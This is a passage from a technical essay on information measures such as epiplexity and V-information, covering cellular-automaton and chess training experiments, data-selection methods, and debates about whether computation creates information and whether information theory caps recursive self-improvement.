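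The same paper tried a different score, based on how much of the encoder's output the random network's features can predict. The resulting encoder's output was much more predictable on new images. A linear formula removed 84% of the prediction error, compared with 19% for the encoder trained with masked images and the original score. But the new encoder's classification accuracy was only 3.3%.

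## Which computations create learnable structure, and does it make models more capable?

A pseudorandom generator adds only apparent randomness, and a transformation that is easy to undo adds very little randomness or structure. Computations that create learnable structure must lie between these extremes, but no general theorem identifies them. Finzi and colleagues looked for them by training transformers on the output of simple programs and estimating epiplexity from the training runs, mostly with requential coding. They published most of these estimates as graphs, without exact figures.

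### Three rules for a row of cells

Rule 30 belongs to a family called elementary cellular automata. A cell and its two neighbours can hold eight different patterns, and each rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to every pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues compared three of them. Written as formulas for a cell's next value, they are:

rule 15: NOT left

rule 30: left XOR (centre OR right)

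rule 54: centre XOR (left OR right)

Each network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The networks had one to nine layers, and there were about 1.6 million rows to predict, totaling 100 million cells.

Under rule 15, every step moves the row one place to the right and flips all the cells. The flips cancel out over 48 steps, so the answer is the original row moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss never fell, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling as the computing budget grew. Part of the row remained unpredictable, but estimated epiplexity was high.

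Rules 30 and 54 have the same formula with two cells swapped, and they take the same time to run. A program's length and running time are therefore a poor guide to how much structure a network will find in its output. The number of steps also matters, since networks could learn to predict rule 30 when it ran for only eight steps.

These results also depend on the observer being a transformer that predicts the final row directly. An ordinary program could run any of the three rules on all 1.6 million rows with about 5 billion cell updates. This takes a laptop seconds, and is less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that the smallest network needs to process the data. The formal definition of epiplexity allows any program that is fast enough, so given the time the networks had, all three datasets would have very little epiplexity and practically no entropy. Finzi and colleagues mention that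 one could restrict the definition to models that a given training method can reach, and the measured values make sense only under some such restriction.

A chaotic system can produce randomness and structure together. In the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, a small error in the starting state grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of Lyapunov time. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state 30 units later from a starting state with 10-bit precision. By then the initial error would have doubled about 43 times, so the starting state is useless for the prediction, and a model that never saw it reached almost the same loss. A model can still learn where the system spends its time, a region shaped like a pair of butterfly wings. The trained model learned a reasonable approximation of this region, and the epiplexity estimate was nearly the same with or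 without the starting state.

### Predicting what the generator already knew

Producing data can be much easier than predicting it. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the culprit's name at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the culprit first and written the clues afterwards.

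The mathematical version starts with a random string Z. A program runs f once to compute f(Z), then publishes the result along with part of Z and hides the rest. To predict f(Z) from the visible part, a model must reason about the hidden part, which the program never had to do.

In one experiment, Z was a row of 32 cells and f was four steps of rule 30. Finzi and colleagues hid the first h cells, with h from 0 to 5. The networks always reached the lowest possible loss, which is h bits per row, but the training computation they needed grew exponentially with h. Estimated epiplexity also grew with h. The exponential growth is consistent with a strategy of trying all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells, running the rule on each, and discarding candidates as the output cells appear one by one. This strategy is only inferred from the training computation, since Finzi and colleagues did not look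 for it inside the networks, and six values of h are not many for identifying an exponential.

Another experiment used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each sequence had 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and its own random table of probabilities. The model received the table with the entries for h of the eight symbols removed. After a symbol whose entries are visible, the model can read the best prediction from the table. After any other symbol, it has to estimate the probabilities from what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

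When the table was partly hidden, the networks' final loss matched the lowest achievable with both methods. They first learned to read the table and later learned to estimate the missing odds. Estimated epiplexity was higher than when the table was fully visible or fully hidden, because each of those cases requires only one method. The program that generated the sequences only looks up odds and draws symbols, so the networks learned a method, estimating odds, that the program does not contain.

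This contradicts the idea that a model trained to imitate its data can at best reproduce the process that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues argue that the effect isn't limited to models that predict one symbol at a time. Any model that must calculate the probability of an example has to account for the hidden variables behind it. A variational autoencoder, for instance, uses a separate network, called an encoder, to infer those variables during training, but doesn't need the encoder to generate new examples.

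### Does the generator's length set a limit?

Finzi and colleagues conjecture that a dataset's epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generated it by any amount. Suppose a program G turns k random bits, U_k, into data within time T₁, and the observer has a somewhat longer time limit T₂. A natural guess would be that

S_T₂(G(U_k)) ≤ |G| + c₁ whenever T₂ > T₁ + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂ that work for every G. The conjecture is that no such constants exist. An observer with more time than the generator used could then still need a far longer program to predict the data than the one that made them. With unlimited time, brute force closes this gap.

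Finzi and colleagues call this likely but have no proof, and their induction experiments are weak evidence for it. The conjecture concerns the shortest adequate program, and in both experiments that program is short. The counting method for Markov chains takes only a few lines of code, and so does a loop that tries the 32 ways to fill in five cells. The networks needed many more bits to store these methods, but the extra bits come from using a network and aren't evidence for the conjecture.

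Their theorem that high-epiplexity data exist doesn't settle the conjecture either. The program that generates the data in that proof has to contain the secret key, so it is longer than the epiplexity the theorem guarantees. Even if the conjecture is proved, the excess might be small in practice, since an excess that grows as slowly as log n eventually passes any constant. The conjecture would be important for machine learning if a short program could generate data on which larger and larger models keep doing better, as they seem to on some natural data.

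### Gliders, and a sudden drop in structure

The best candidates are systems where simple rules lead to complicated behaviour. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell on a grid survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. This rule can produce recognisable objects, such as gliders, which travel across the grid, and guns, which keep firing gliders. An observer with enough time can predict the grid by running the rule, while one with less time can still learn to recognise the objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions. Describing them takes far more bits than describing the rule.

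Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence by comparing two observers, one with far more time than the other. A system is emergent if both need almost the same amount of structure to predict a single step, but the observer with less time needs more structure than the other to predict many steps, and this difference keeps growing as the grid grows. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

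They looked for the effect in rule 54, this time over 64 steps, with two kinds of network. A direct network predicted the final row immediately, while a looped network wrote out intermediate rows first. In the relevant version, the looped network wrote 16 rows, each four steps after the last. The extra rows added to its totals for both computing time and bits.

At small computing budgets, direct networks gave the shorter total description of the data, and their estimated epiplexity rose with the budget. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning more about gliders and collisions. Beyond a certain budget, the looped network gave the shorter description, and both the total description length and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the network had learned the rule itself and was running it. Looped networks that wrote out only two, four or eight rows never beat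 the direct ones.

So beyond the threshold, an observer with more computing power describes the same data in fewer bits and with less structure. If it runs the rule, it also predicts better. Epiplexity was high before the threshold because the networks had to learn shortcuts for a calculation they couldn't carry out. Higher epiplexity can therefore reflect what a system can't compute, and doesn't necessarily mean that the system is more capable.

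Chess is a more extreme case. A short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end (minimax), but the time required grows exponentially with board size. AlphaZero's network, with tens of millions of parameters, contains much more structure than that program but could not beat it.

Finzi and colleagues consider such reversals uncommon. The short program behind natural data might be something like a simulation of physics, which no realistic observer could run. At ordinary budgets, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure in text or images.

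### Chess games written in two orders

Higher epiplexity could still make a network more useful for tasks it was not trained on. Two networks can reach the same loss on different datasets after learning very different amounts, and the one that learned more has more internal structure to reuse. Finzi and colleagues tested this on chess games from Lichess. They wrote each game either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves.

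Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on game records in two orders, with either the moves or the final position first. A model given the moves can find the final position by a simple calculation, but a model given the position has to infer how the players could have reached it. The position-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two orders did not differ.

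They then fine-tuned networks with 10 million parameters on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples of each. One was to solve chess puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2,000. The other was to evaluate positions by sorting them into nine categories, based on scores from the chess engine Stockfish, that show which side is ahead and by how much. Networks trained in the two orders did equally well on the puzzles, but the position-first network was significantly more accurate on the evaluation task.

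This fits the hypothesis, but the layout of the training data could be a simpler explanation. In the evaluation task, the model reads a position and then gives an answer, the same layout as the position-first games. The moves-first network had hardly ever had to predict anything from a position. However, the appendix describes the puzzles as sequences of moves, which should favour the moves-first network, and it had no advantage on them. With one dataset, one network size and two tasks, the experiment can't separate the effect of layout from that of epiplexity.

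Finzi and colleagues emphasise that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any specific task. Epiplexity measures all the structure a model extracts, including structure irrelevant to the task.

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two datasets around this gap. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning data unlike the training data.) Each sequence had a long background and a short ending, and the task was to tell whether two symbols in the ending belonged to the same group. Dataset A had an elaborate, repetitive background, but only 10% of its endings contained the relevant pattern. Dataset B had a simpler background, and 95% of its endings contained the pattern. A scored higher on Li's measure of structure in all three runs. After the background changed, networks trained on B were more accurate than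 those trained on A by 25 and 47 percentage points in two runs, and slightly less accurate in the third.

Li measured structure by the lowest validation loss a network reached, counting a lower loss as more structure. Unlike epiplexity, this measure would give a good score to a very repetitive dataset with hardly anything to learn, so the experiment doesn't directly test the loss-curve estimate. But the argument behind the experiment applies to any measure that ignores the task, because one can always add structure that the task doesn't need.

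### Choosing training data

Epiplexity's practical value depends on how often structure learned from one source helps elsewhere. An early hint came in 2024, when Shiyang Zhang and others found that pretraining on cellular automaton rules with complex behaviour, the class that includes rule 54, helped later tasks more than pretraining on other rules. They used older measures of complexity, but their result is consistent with rule 54's high epiplexity.

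Finzi and colleagues also suggest that epiplexity helps explain why pretraining on text has helped with robot control, theorem proving and forecasting, while pretraining on images has not had such broad benefits. Text had the highest estimated epiplexity of the data they compared. But people also write about robots, proofs and forecasts, so some of the benefit of pretraining on text may come from its subject matter.

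A closer comparison involves Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), a method for choosing training data by Yiding Jiang and others, two of whom also worked on the epiplexity paper. During training, ADO fits a curve to the loss on each part of the dataset and draws more data from the parts where the loss is falling fastest. Its designers had trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Compared with ordinary sampling, ADO gave better results on seven language tasks and lower perplexity on two other collections of text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

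Finzi and colleagues reanalyzed these runs and found that ADO's data also had higher epiplexity, although ADO was not designed to raise it. They used the prequential estimate, and because ADO keeps changing the data mix, they had to measure the final model's loss on all the data it was trained on. The comparison has only two data points, ADO and ordinary sampling.

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped propose the measure, tried to raise epiplexity deliberately. They first trained a separate model of 124 million parameters on each of the five largest parts of the Pile. Models trained on parts with higher epiplexity tended to do better on average across seven tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points it is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

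Their selection method, EpiSelect, predicts how much epiplexity the next batch from each source would add. Suppose the loss on a source after n tokens is

L(n) = ε + b·n^−α

where ε is the loss that no amount of data removes. The prequential estimate is the area between the loss curve and its current level. Another token lowers that level along the whole curve, so the area grows by

−n·L′(n) = α·(L(n) − ε)

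This is the exponent that governs how fast the loss falls, multiplied by how far the loss still has to fall. Like the estimate, it is zero for pure noise, and soon becomes very small for simple patterns. EpiSelect uses a version of this formula in which data from one source can also lower the loss on another. It samples more from sources with a higher predicted gain.

Su and colleagues tested it on the Common Pile, a more balanced collection of text from 30 sources, and trained every model on 15 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks, with the standard deviation over three runs.

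| Selection method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 38.7% ± 0.5 | 42.2% ± 0.2 |
| ADO | 39.4% ± 0.2 | 42.8% ± 0.2 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% ± 0.3 | 43.3% ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect was no better than ADO for the small models and half a point better for the larger ones. The larger models' gain is on real tasks and exceeds the variation between runs, but it is small. ADO already favours sources whose loss is falling quickly, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of making that idea more explicit.

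Su and colleagues changed datasets after finding that a model trained only on the Pile's largest part, a set of web pages, did better than one trained with ADO's selection. Those pages made up 41% of the text they used, and they could predict how well each selection method would do from how it used them. This weakens the earlier evidence from ADO, because its gains on the Pile may have come largely from its choice of web pages. The finding comes from small models, so it may not carry over fully to the 1.3-billion-parameter runs that Finzi and colleagues analysed.

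### Generating training data

Epiplexity can also serve as a reward for a program that writes training data. In EpiGen, another method by Su and colleagues, one copy of the language model GPT-2 writes text and another copy trains on it. The writer's reward is how much each round of training lowers the learner's loss on all the text the writer has produced so far.

Two alternative rewards failed in ways that resemble rules 15 and 30. Rewarding the writer for predictable text made it repeat itself, with repeats making up 47% of its four-token sequences, compared with 3% in real text. Rewarding it only for the learner's progress on the latest batch made the text drift towards noise, with a perplexity of 170 under the original GPT-2, compared with 25 for real text. EpiGen's text had a perplexity of 58 and very little repetition, close to the text GPT-2 produces with no further training.

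The learner's average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7 after it trained on EpiGen's text. Most of this gain had little to do with the reward, since training on text from a fixed copy of GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0. About 2.2 of EpiGen's 2.8 points came from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's score had a standard deviation of 9.5 points between runs. The learner also got worse at predicting real text, with its perplexity rising from 24.7 to 27.4. Su and colleagues call the improvement on the language tasks preliminary evidence. When they started both models from random weights, EpiGen brought no improvement, so the method seems to draw on what GPT-2 had already learned from human text.

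No independent group appears to have repeated the automaton, induction or chess experiments, but Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) used the prequential estimate in their own study, *PRECOCIAL*. They had a language model write and repeatedly revise short programs that generate streams of abstract symbols. They trained a small network with 690,000 parameters first on the symbols and then on Wikipedia articles, and kept a revision only if it improved the network's predictions of the articles. They did not use epiplexity in the search but measured it afterwards.

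Across 26 programs, higher epiplexity was associated with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The final loss on the symbols, an estimate of their randomness, was almost uncorrelated with that perplexity (−0.08). The table lists averages for the programs from the Wikipedia searches and for two fixed sources of data. Epiplexity is in nats per token, summed over the training steps.

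| Source of the symbols | Epiplexity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedural generators | 843 | 5.688 |
| Program written by hand | 1,115 | 5.466 |
| Random edits to the model's first program | 1,380 | 5.471 |
| The language model's first program | 1,427 | 5.455 |
| After the last revision | 1,505 | 5.284 |
| After about half the revisions | 1,579 | 5.296 |

Without pretraining on any symbols, the network reached a perplexity of 5.595. Pretraining on the source with the least epiplexity made it worse. The programs the search found had high epiplexity and gave the best predictions. This is better evidence than the ADO comparison, because it covers many more datasets and comes from researchers with no stake in the measure.

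The relationship is much weaker among programs of similar quality. The language model's first programs had 28% more epiplexity than the handwritten one but were hardly any better. In two of the three Wikipedia searches, the program from halfway through had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final programs did slightly better on average. For networks of this size, the estimate can help researchers rule out poor sources of data, but they would still have to train on the remaining candidates to find the best one.

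## Does computation create information or only make it accessible?

Researchers agree that computation can raise these measures, but they disagree about what an increase means. Xu and colleagues write that V-information "can be created through computation" and that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. Finzi and colleagues also argue that computation creates information. Zhang and colleagues, who built their dataset tests on V-information, say instead that computing a feature from an input can only "make existing information more usable", which leaves the inequality intact. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, similarly hold that the inequality sets a fixed limit on the information available, and that computation gives a learner access to more of it.

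Part of the disagreement is about terminology. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and neither side claims that decrypting a message raises its mutual information with the sender's plans. It is less clear whether an increase in V-information reflects a change in the data or a change in the observer.

### What preprocessing adds

For V-information, a short calculation gives the answer. Let t be a preprocessing step and f a model in V. Applying t to an input and passing the result to f gives the same prediction as one combined model that takes the raw input and does both steps. Let V∘t be the set of all such combined models. Without an input, a combined model predicts whatever f does. Then

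H_V(Y|t(X)) = inf over f in V of E[ log 1/f[t(X)](Y) ] = H_V∘t(Y|X)

I_V(t(X)→Y) = I_V∘t(X→Y)

The original models therefore get exactly as much V-information from the processed data as the combined models get from the raw data. The gain comes from the preprocessor's computation, which V-information counts as part of the observer's ability. For example, giving a logistic regression the XOR of two bits has the same effect as giving it the raw bits and the ability to compute XOR.

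The combined models aren't always better. If t replaces every input with a zero, they can only make constant predictions, and V-information falls to zero. An observer who keeps the raw data alongside the processed version avoids this risk.

Suppose an analyst's computer needs 48 hours to break a cipher and one hour to sort the decrypted messages by topic. If V contains only programs that run within an hour, breaking the cipher raises V-information from almost nothing to whatever the plaintext provides. If V allows 49 hours, the ciphertext already provides at least that much. So whether the 48 hours of work created usable information depends on the time limit we choose for V. Avidan and colleagues' inequality for quantum side information involves the same tradeoff between computing time and usable information.

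A preprocessor can also contribute stored results. An RSA decryption program contains a private key. The public key determines the private key, so in Shannon's theory the private key adds no information. An outsider would have to factor a huge number to find it, but its owner chose the factors first and then multiplied them. When the owner decrypts a message for the analyst, V-information therefore includes the benefit of a key that the analyst could not feasibly have computed.

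### When mutual information is a ceiling

If preprocessing only makes existing information more usable, V-information should never exceed mutual information. Whether it can depends on how well the models predict Y without any input. For any V with finite entropies,

I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) + [H_V(Y|∅) − H(Y)] − [H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X)]

Neither bracket can be negative, because no model predicts better on average than the true probabilities. H_V(Y|∅) − H(Y) is the extra expected loss from predicting Y without X when no model in V can assign each outcome its true probability. H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X) is the V-entropy gap.

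The bracket with ∅ is zero if V can express the true overall frequencies of Y, or come as close to them as we like, which is why V-information can't then exceed the mutual information. The data-processing inequality extends the limit to anything computed from X:

I_V(t(X)→Y) ≤ I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

No preprocessing can raise V-information above the mutual information in the raw data. For such predictive families, which include ordinary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues' description is exactly right.

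It fails for some unusual families. Let Y be a fair coin flip and let X equal Y. Suppose every model in V must give heads a probability of either 99% or 1%, although it can choose between them according to the input. Without X, a model is confidently right half the time and confidently wrong the other half:

H_V(Y|∅) = ½ log(1/0.99) + ½ log(1/0.01) ≈ 3.33 bits

H_V(Y|X) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 bits

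I_V(X→Y) = ½ log 99 ≈ 3.31 bits

So X has 3.3 bits of V-information about a variable with only one bit of entropy. The other 2.3 bits come from the penalty for forced overconfidence, which X removes. If the only allowed probabilities were 99.9% and 0.1%, the V-information would be about 5 bits, and it grows without limit as the allowed probabilities approach 100% and 0%.

Optional ignorance doesn't rule out this family, because V can contain models that always predict 99% or always predict 1%. The example also exceeds the upper limit that Zhang and colleagues give for their tests, which is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, or one bit for a coin flip. Their limit holds for a language model that can learn the overall label frequencies. A researcher can check this by comparing the loss of the model trained without inputs to the entropy of the label frequencies. If the loss is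 much higher, part of the measured V-information comes from a poor baseline.

### A fixed ceiling with growing access

Zenil and colleagues define a quantity that always stays below the ceiling. Let M be an unknown mechanism, D the available observations and B fixed background information. Let A_b be the set of procedures that a learner can carry out within a budget b. The accessible information is the most that the output of any such procedure reveals about M:

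I_b^acc(M; D, B) = sup over A in A_b of I(M; A(D, B))

A larger budget allows every procedure that a smaller one does, so raising the budget can't lower accessible information. By the data-processing inequality, accessible information is at most I(M; D, B). This requires no condition on the learner's baseline, because the definition uses mutual information rather than prediction loss.

Their example is a row of n cells with a single 1 at a random position M and zeros everywhere else. The whole row identifies M, so it contains log n bits about M. A learner who inspects b cells finds the 1 with probability b/n and then has no uncertainty left. Otherwise the 1 is equally likely to be in any of the other n − b cells, which leaves log(n − b) bits. The inspected cells therefore provide

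log n − ((n − b)/n) · log(n − b)

With 1,024 cells, the learner can gain at most 10 bits. One inspection provides about 0.01 bits on average, and ten provide about 0.11. After 512 inspections, the learner has either found the 1 or narrowed it down to half the row, for an average of 5.5 bits. It takes 1,023 inspections to guarantee all 10 bits, since the 1 must be in the last cell if it is not in any of the others.

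Preprocessing can help this learner a lot. Suppose someone reads the whole row and rewrites it so that the first ten cells give the position in binary. The learner now gets 10 bits from ten inspections instead of 0.11, although the complete row contains 10 bits about M in either form.

The budget in this example limits how much the learner reads, not how much it computes afterwards. Noguer i Alonso draws this distinction in *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a theoretical paper on what investors can learn from market data. Economists' models of "rational inattention" limit the number of bits an agent takes in, whereas a computational limit can hide structure in data that the agent has read in full. With Goldreich and Levin's generator, for example, an observer can read both f(x) and r, which together determine the parity bit x·r, and still have no feasible way to calculate it.

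When the limit is computational, accessible information also depends on which outputs we allow. If a procedure could simply copy f(x) and r, its output would have almost a full bit of mutual information with x·r, because mutual information doesn't count the computation needed for decoding. Accessible information would then reach its ceiling at once, and extra computation would seem useless. Zenil and colleagues avoid this by restricting outputs to the kind of prediction, description or decision the task requires. If the output must be a single bit, the accessible information about x·r is negligible for a polynomial-time procedure and almost a full bit for one with unlimited time.

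A short program can describe an endless series of ever larger searches, and the classical theorems apply to the series as a whole. But Zenil and colleagues point out that describing a search doesn't make its result available until someone runs it. They also distinguish computation, which can bring a learner closer to the limit set by its existing data, from new measurements, which can raise that limit.

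### Surface and depth information

Philosophers have debated the same question about logic. In the early 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. Suppose tomorrow could be rainy or dry, and windy or calm, which gives four possibilities. "It will be rainy and windy" rules out three of them. "It will be rainy" follows from this and rules out two of the same three. The premises of a valid argument always rule out everything the conclusion does, so by this measure deduction adds no information.

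By this standard, every theorem of arithmetic is uninformative to anyone who accepts the axioms. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", as D'Agostino recounts in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013). A common reply was that a theorem can be psychologically new even though the axioms objectively contain it. Hintikka objected that this would reduce mathematics to a kind of therapy for removing the mental blocks that stop us seeing what we have already asserted.

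Hintikka himself distinguished two objective kinds of information, surface information and depth information. A statement may leave open possibilities that look genuine but contain a hidden contradiction, which only logical inference can expose. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka explains that surface information takes these apparent possibilities into account and depth information does not. Deduction removes apparent possibilities, so it can increase surface information but never depth information. Depth information is a fixed upper limit, much like mutual information in Zenil and colleagues' account.

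D'Agostino and Floridi explain in *The enduring scandal of deduction* (2008) that surface information is computable and depth information is not. In first-order logic, which can make statements about "every" or "some" object, no program can decide for every statement whether it is a logical truth. Hintikka thought it "well-nigh absurd" to measure information in a way that might leave us never able to find out how much we have.

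Hintikka's distinction between surface and depth information doesn't help with propositional logic, which combines whole statements using words such as "and", "or" and "not". A truth table can settle any question in propositional logic by listing every combination of true and false, so Hintikka treated the two as equal. But a truth table for 300 basic statements has 2^300 rows, about 10^90. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore required a measure of information to be feasible to compute, whereas Hintikka had required it to be computable.

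They proposed a hierarchy of logics based on how often an argument uses "virtual information", meaning temporary assumptions that the premises don't contain. Concluding Q from "P or Q" and "not P" uses none. To conclude R from "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R", we must suppose P, then suppose the alternative, and find that R follows either way. At the lowest level, which allows no such assumptions, a program can check whether a conclusion follows in time that grows at most with the square of the problem's size. Each higher level allows assumptions to be nested to a greater fixed depth. Checking takes polynomial time at every level, but it takes longer at higher levels. Together the levels cover all of classical propositional logic. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extended the approach to first-order logic as an alternative to Hintikka's account.

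This hierarchy plays the same role as Zenil and colleagues' growing budgets. A conclusion can be informative to a reasoner at one level and already obvious to one at a higher level, without either being mistaken.

### Information in the data themselves

V-information, accessible information and surface information all concern a question whose answer the data or premises already determine, at least in part, so it makes sense to say that computation makes the answer accessible. Pseudoentropy, time-bounded entropy and epiplexity measure the content of the data themselves, without reference to a separate target, and their values can exceed the amount of information in the source.

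"Access" is the wrong word for pseudoentropy, as a pseudorandom generator illustrates. The generator's short seed doesn't contain a million bits of randomness for an observer to uncover, and more computing power would lower the output's apparent entropy. It is reasonable to say that the generator created the extra bits, as long as this means bits that look random to an observer with limited computing time.

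The case is less settled for epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues claim in an appendix heading that a deterministic transformation can increase both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, but the theorem under that heading covers only entropy. However, their theorem on the existence of structured data implies that such a transformation can increase epiplexity if one-way functions exist. The data in that theorem consist of a random string x, which has almost no epiplexity by itself, followed by F_K(x), which a fast deterministic program computes from x.

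But that program contains the key K, so the data's structure may simply have come from the program. Computation would create information in a stronger sense if it produced data with more epiplexity than the length of the generating program can account for. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that such data exist but haven't proved it.

We can separate the two cases by giving the observer the generator's code and measuring the epiplexity that remains. If the observer has the key K, a short program can use it to predict F_K(x), so almost no epiplexity remains. Noguer i Alonso makes the same point about a program that simulates financial crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices may have to discover how falling prices force indebted investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. If the learner also receives the program's source code, the epiplexity of the prices "can collapse",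 because the code describes the mechanism.

Such a collapse happens only if the observer has time to use the code. Giving a network the eight bits that specify rule 54 hardly reduces what it has to learn about gliders if it lacks the compute to run the rule. Similarly, AlphaZero's training code does little to help someone predict the trained program's moves if they lack the compute for the training run.

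## Do information-theoretic ceilings on self-improvement survive?

An AI system that trains on its own output is processing data it already has, so the classical theorems seem to limit how far it can improve. Researchers have made three arguments for such a ceiling, based on the number of bits in the improved program, the number of bits of information a model has about its task, and what a model would become if it imitated itself perfectly. The mathematics is correct in each case, but it doesn't always limit what people ordinarily call improvement.

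### Thirty bits in a billion rounds

In June 2008, Mahoney asked a mailing list for a formal model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which agents make themselves more intelligent (*Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney, 2008). The model had to exclude selection by an outside judge and any outside information on how to improve. Mahoney posted a draft paper on the subject that September. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the draft's definitions.

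A goal gives a score to every output a program could produce. Roughly, one program improves on another if its output scores higher after the same running time. A self-improving program P₁ prints an improved program P₂, which prints P₃, and so on without end.

Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. To print P_n, a program needs only a copy of P₁, the number n, and a loop that runs P₁, then runs whatever P₁ printed, and continues until it reaches P_n. So

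K(P_n) ≤ K(P₁) + log n + 2 log log n + c

The constant c covers the loop, and the term before it covers marking where the number n ends. For a billion rounds, log n is about 30 bits and the marking takes about 10 more, which together is less than a computer typically uses to store a six-letter word.

The complexity does have to rise a little. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a message from Peter de Blanc, who imagined a machine that builds copies of itself and increases the model number by one each time. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, but that machine has infinitely many different descendants, so some of them must be more complex.

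The bound holds only if no information enters from outside. In a message quoted by Denis (2008) in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney included this condition in the definition of RSI, which excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. Yampolskiy infers from the bound that self-improving systems could gain very little knowledge in practice.

That conclusion needs a link between complexity and ability. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney cites a theorem by Shane Legg that provides one. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every bit wrong, although the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to complexity k must therefore have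 complexity of at least about k. By Mahoney's bound, a billion rounds of closed self-improvement could raise the upper limit on k by only about 40 bits.

*Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) answers a similar argument without naming Mahoney. That argument concerns the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program ever stops. Yudkowsky accepts that no program can solve it for all programs much longer than itself, and that a closed system without a source of randomness can't increase its complexity. But these are upper limits, and they don't imply that a more complex program can do more. Adding random bits to a program, for example, raises its complexity without making it more capable. Yudkowsky would also be astonished if a 500-state Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, could solve the halting problem even for all machines with up to 50 states. If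 real programs are that far below the limit, they could improve a lot without exceeding it.

Yudkowsky's example is a short program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived, and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly greater than the program's length.

Mahoney's bound also leaves out running time. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* discusses a later version of the argument, and one commenter there points out that a program can improve itself by finding a faster program that makes the same inferences. Similarly, specifying a million games of self-play adds only about 20 bits to AlphaZero's description, although running them takes a lot of computation.

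Mahoney's definition of improvement depends on running time, since it compares outputs after the same number of steps. It also allows a sequence of programs to keep improving forever while their complexity grows only like log n. So the theorem supports the claim that improvement needs very little extra complexity at least as well as it supports a ceiling. In the September exchange, Mahoney conceded that the paper's definitions don't distinguish a self-improving program from a simple one whose output improves with more time.

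McCabe made a similar point about hardware. A billion PCs have roughly the same Kolmogorov complexity as one PC, but they can do far more.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that doesn't mention complexity. Suppose a program can't solve a problem but rewrites itself into one that can. The original program then solved the problem by rewriting itself, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't. This proof works only if "can solve" includes everything a program's descendants will ever do. If "can solve" means solving within a time limit, the contradiction disappears. A program could spend a year rewriting itself and then solve in one second a problem that used to take it a month.

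Some of the ceiling remains. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind without senses couldn't become better at mathematics than an unimaginably large civilisation that a short program could simulate given enough time. For example, it couldn't work out the longest time that any 100-state Turing machine runs before halting. This limit is too remote to matter for any system that someone might build.

### Information-closed and information-open loops

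A model's information about its task is a more natural quantity to limit than the model's complexity. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses this information to explain why training on synthetic data sometimes works very well and sometimes ruins a model.

Let X be whatever determines the right answers to a task, and let Z_t be the model after t rounds of training. In an information-closed loop, the model generates a dataset D_t, and the next model learns from D_t with no help except internal randomness. This gives the chain X → Z_t → D_t → Z_{t+1}, and by the data-processing inequality

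I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

The model's information about X therefore cannot rise. Li and colleagues expect it to fall in practice because samples are finite and training is imperfect.

A loop can escape this bound if it has an external signal S, such as a measurement, a set of tests or a judge that doesn't change with the model. Applying the inequality to the pair (Z_t, S) gives

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S|Z_t)

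The last term is the information the signal S provides about X beyond what the model already has. When it is positive, the loop is information-open and the model can gain information about X. Random sampling can't replace S, because it makes the model's attempts more varied but something else has to pick out the good ones.

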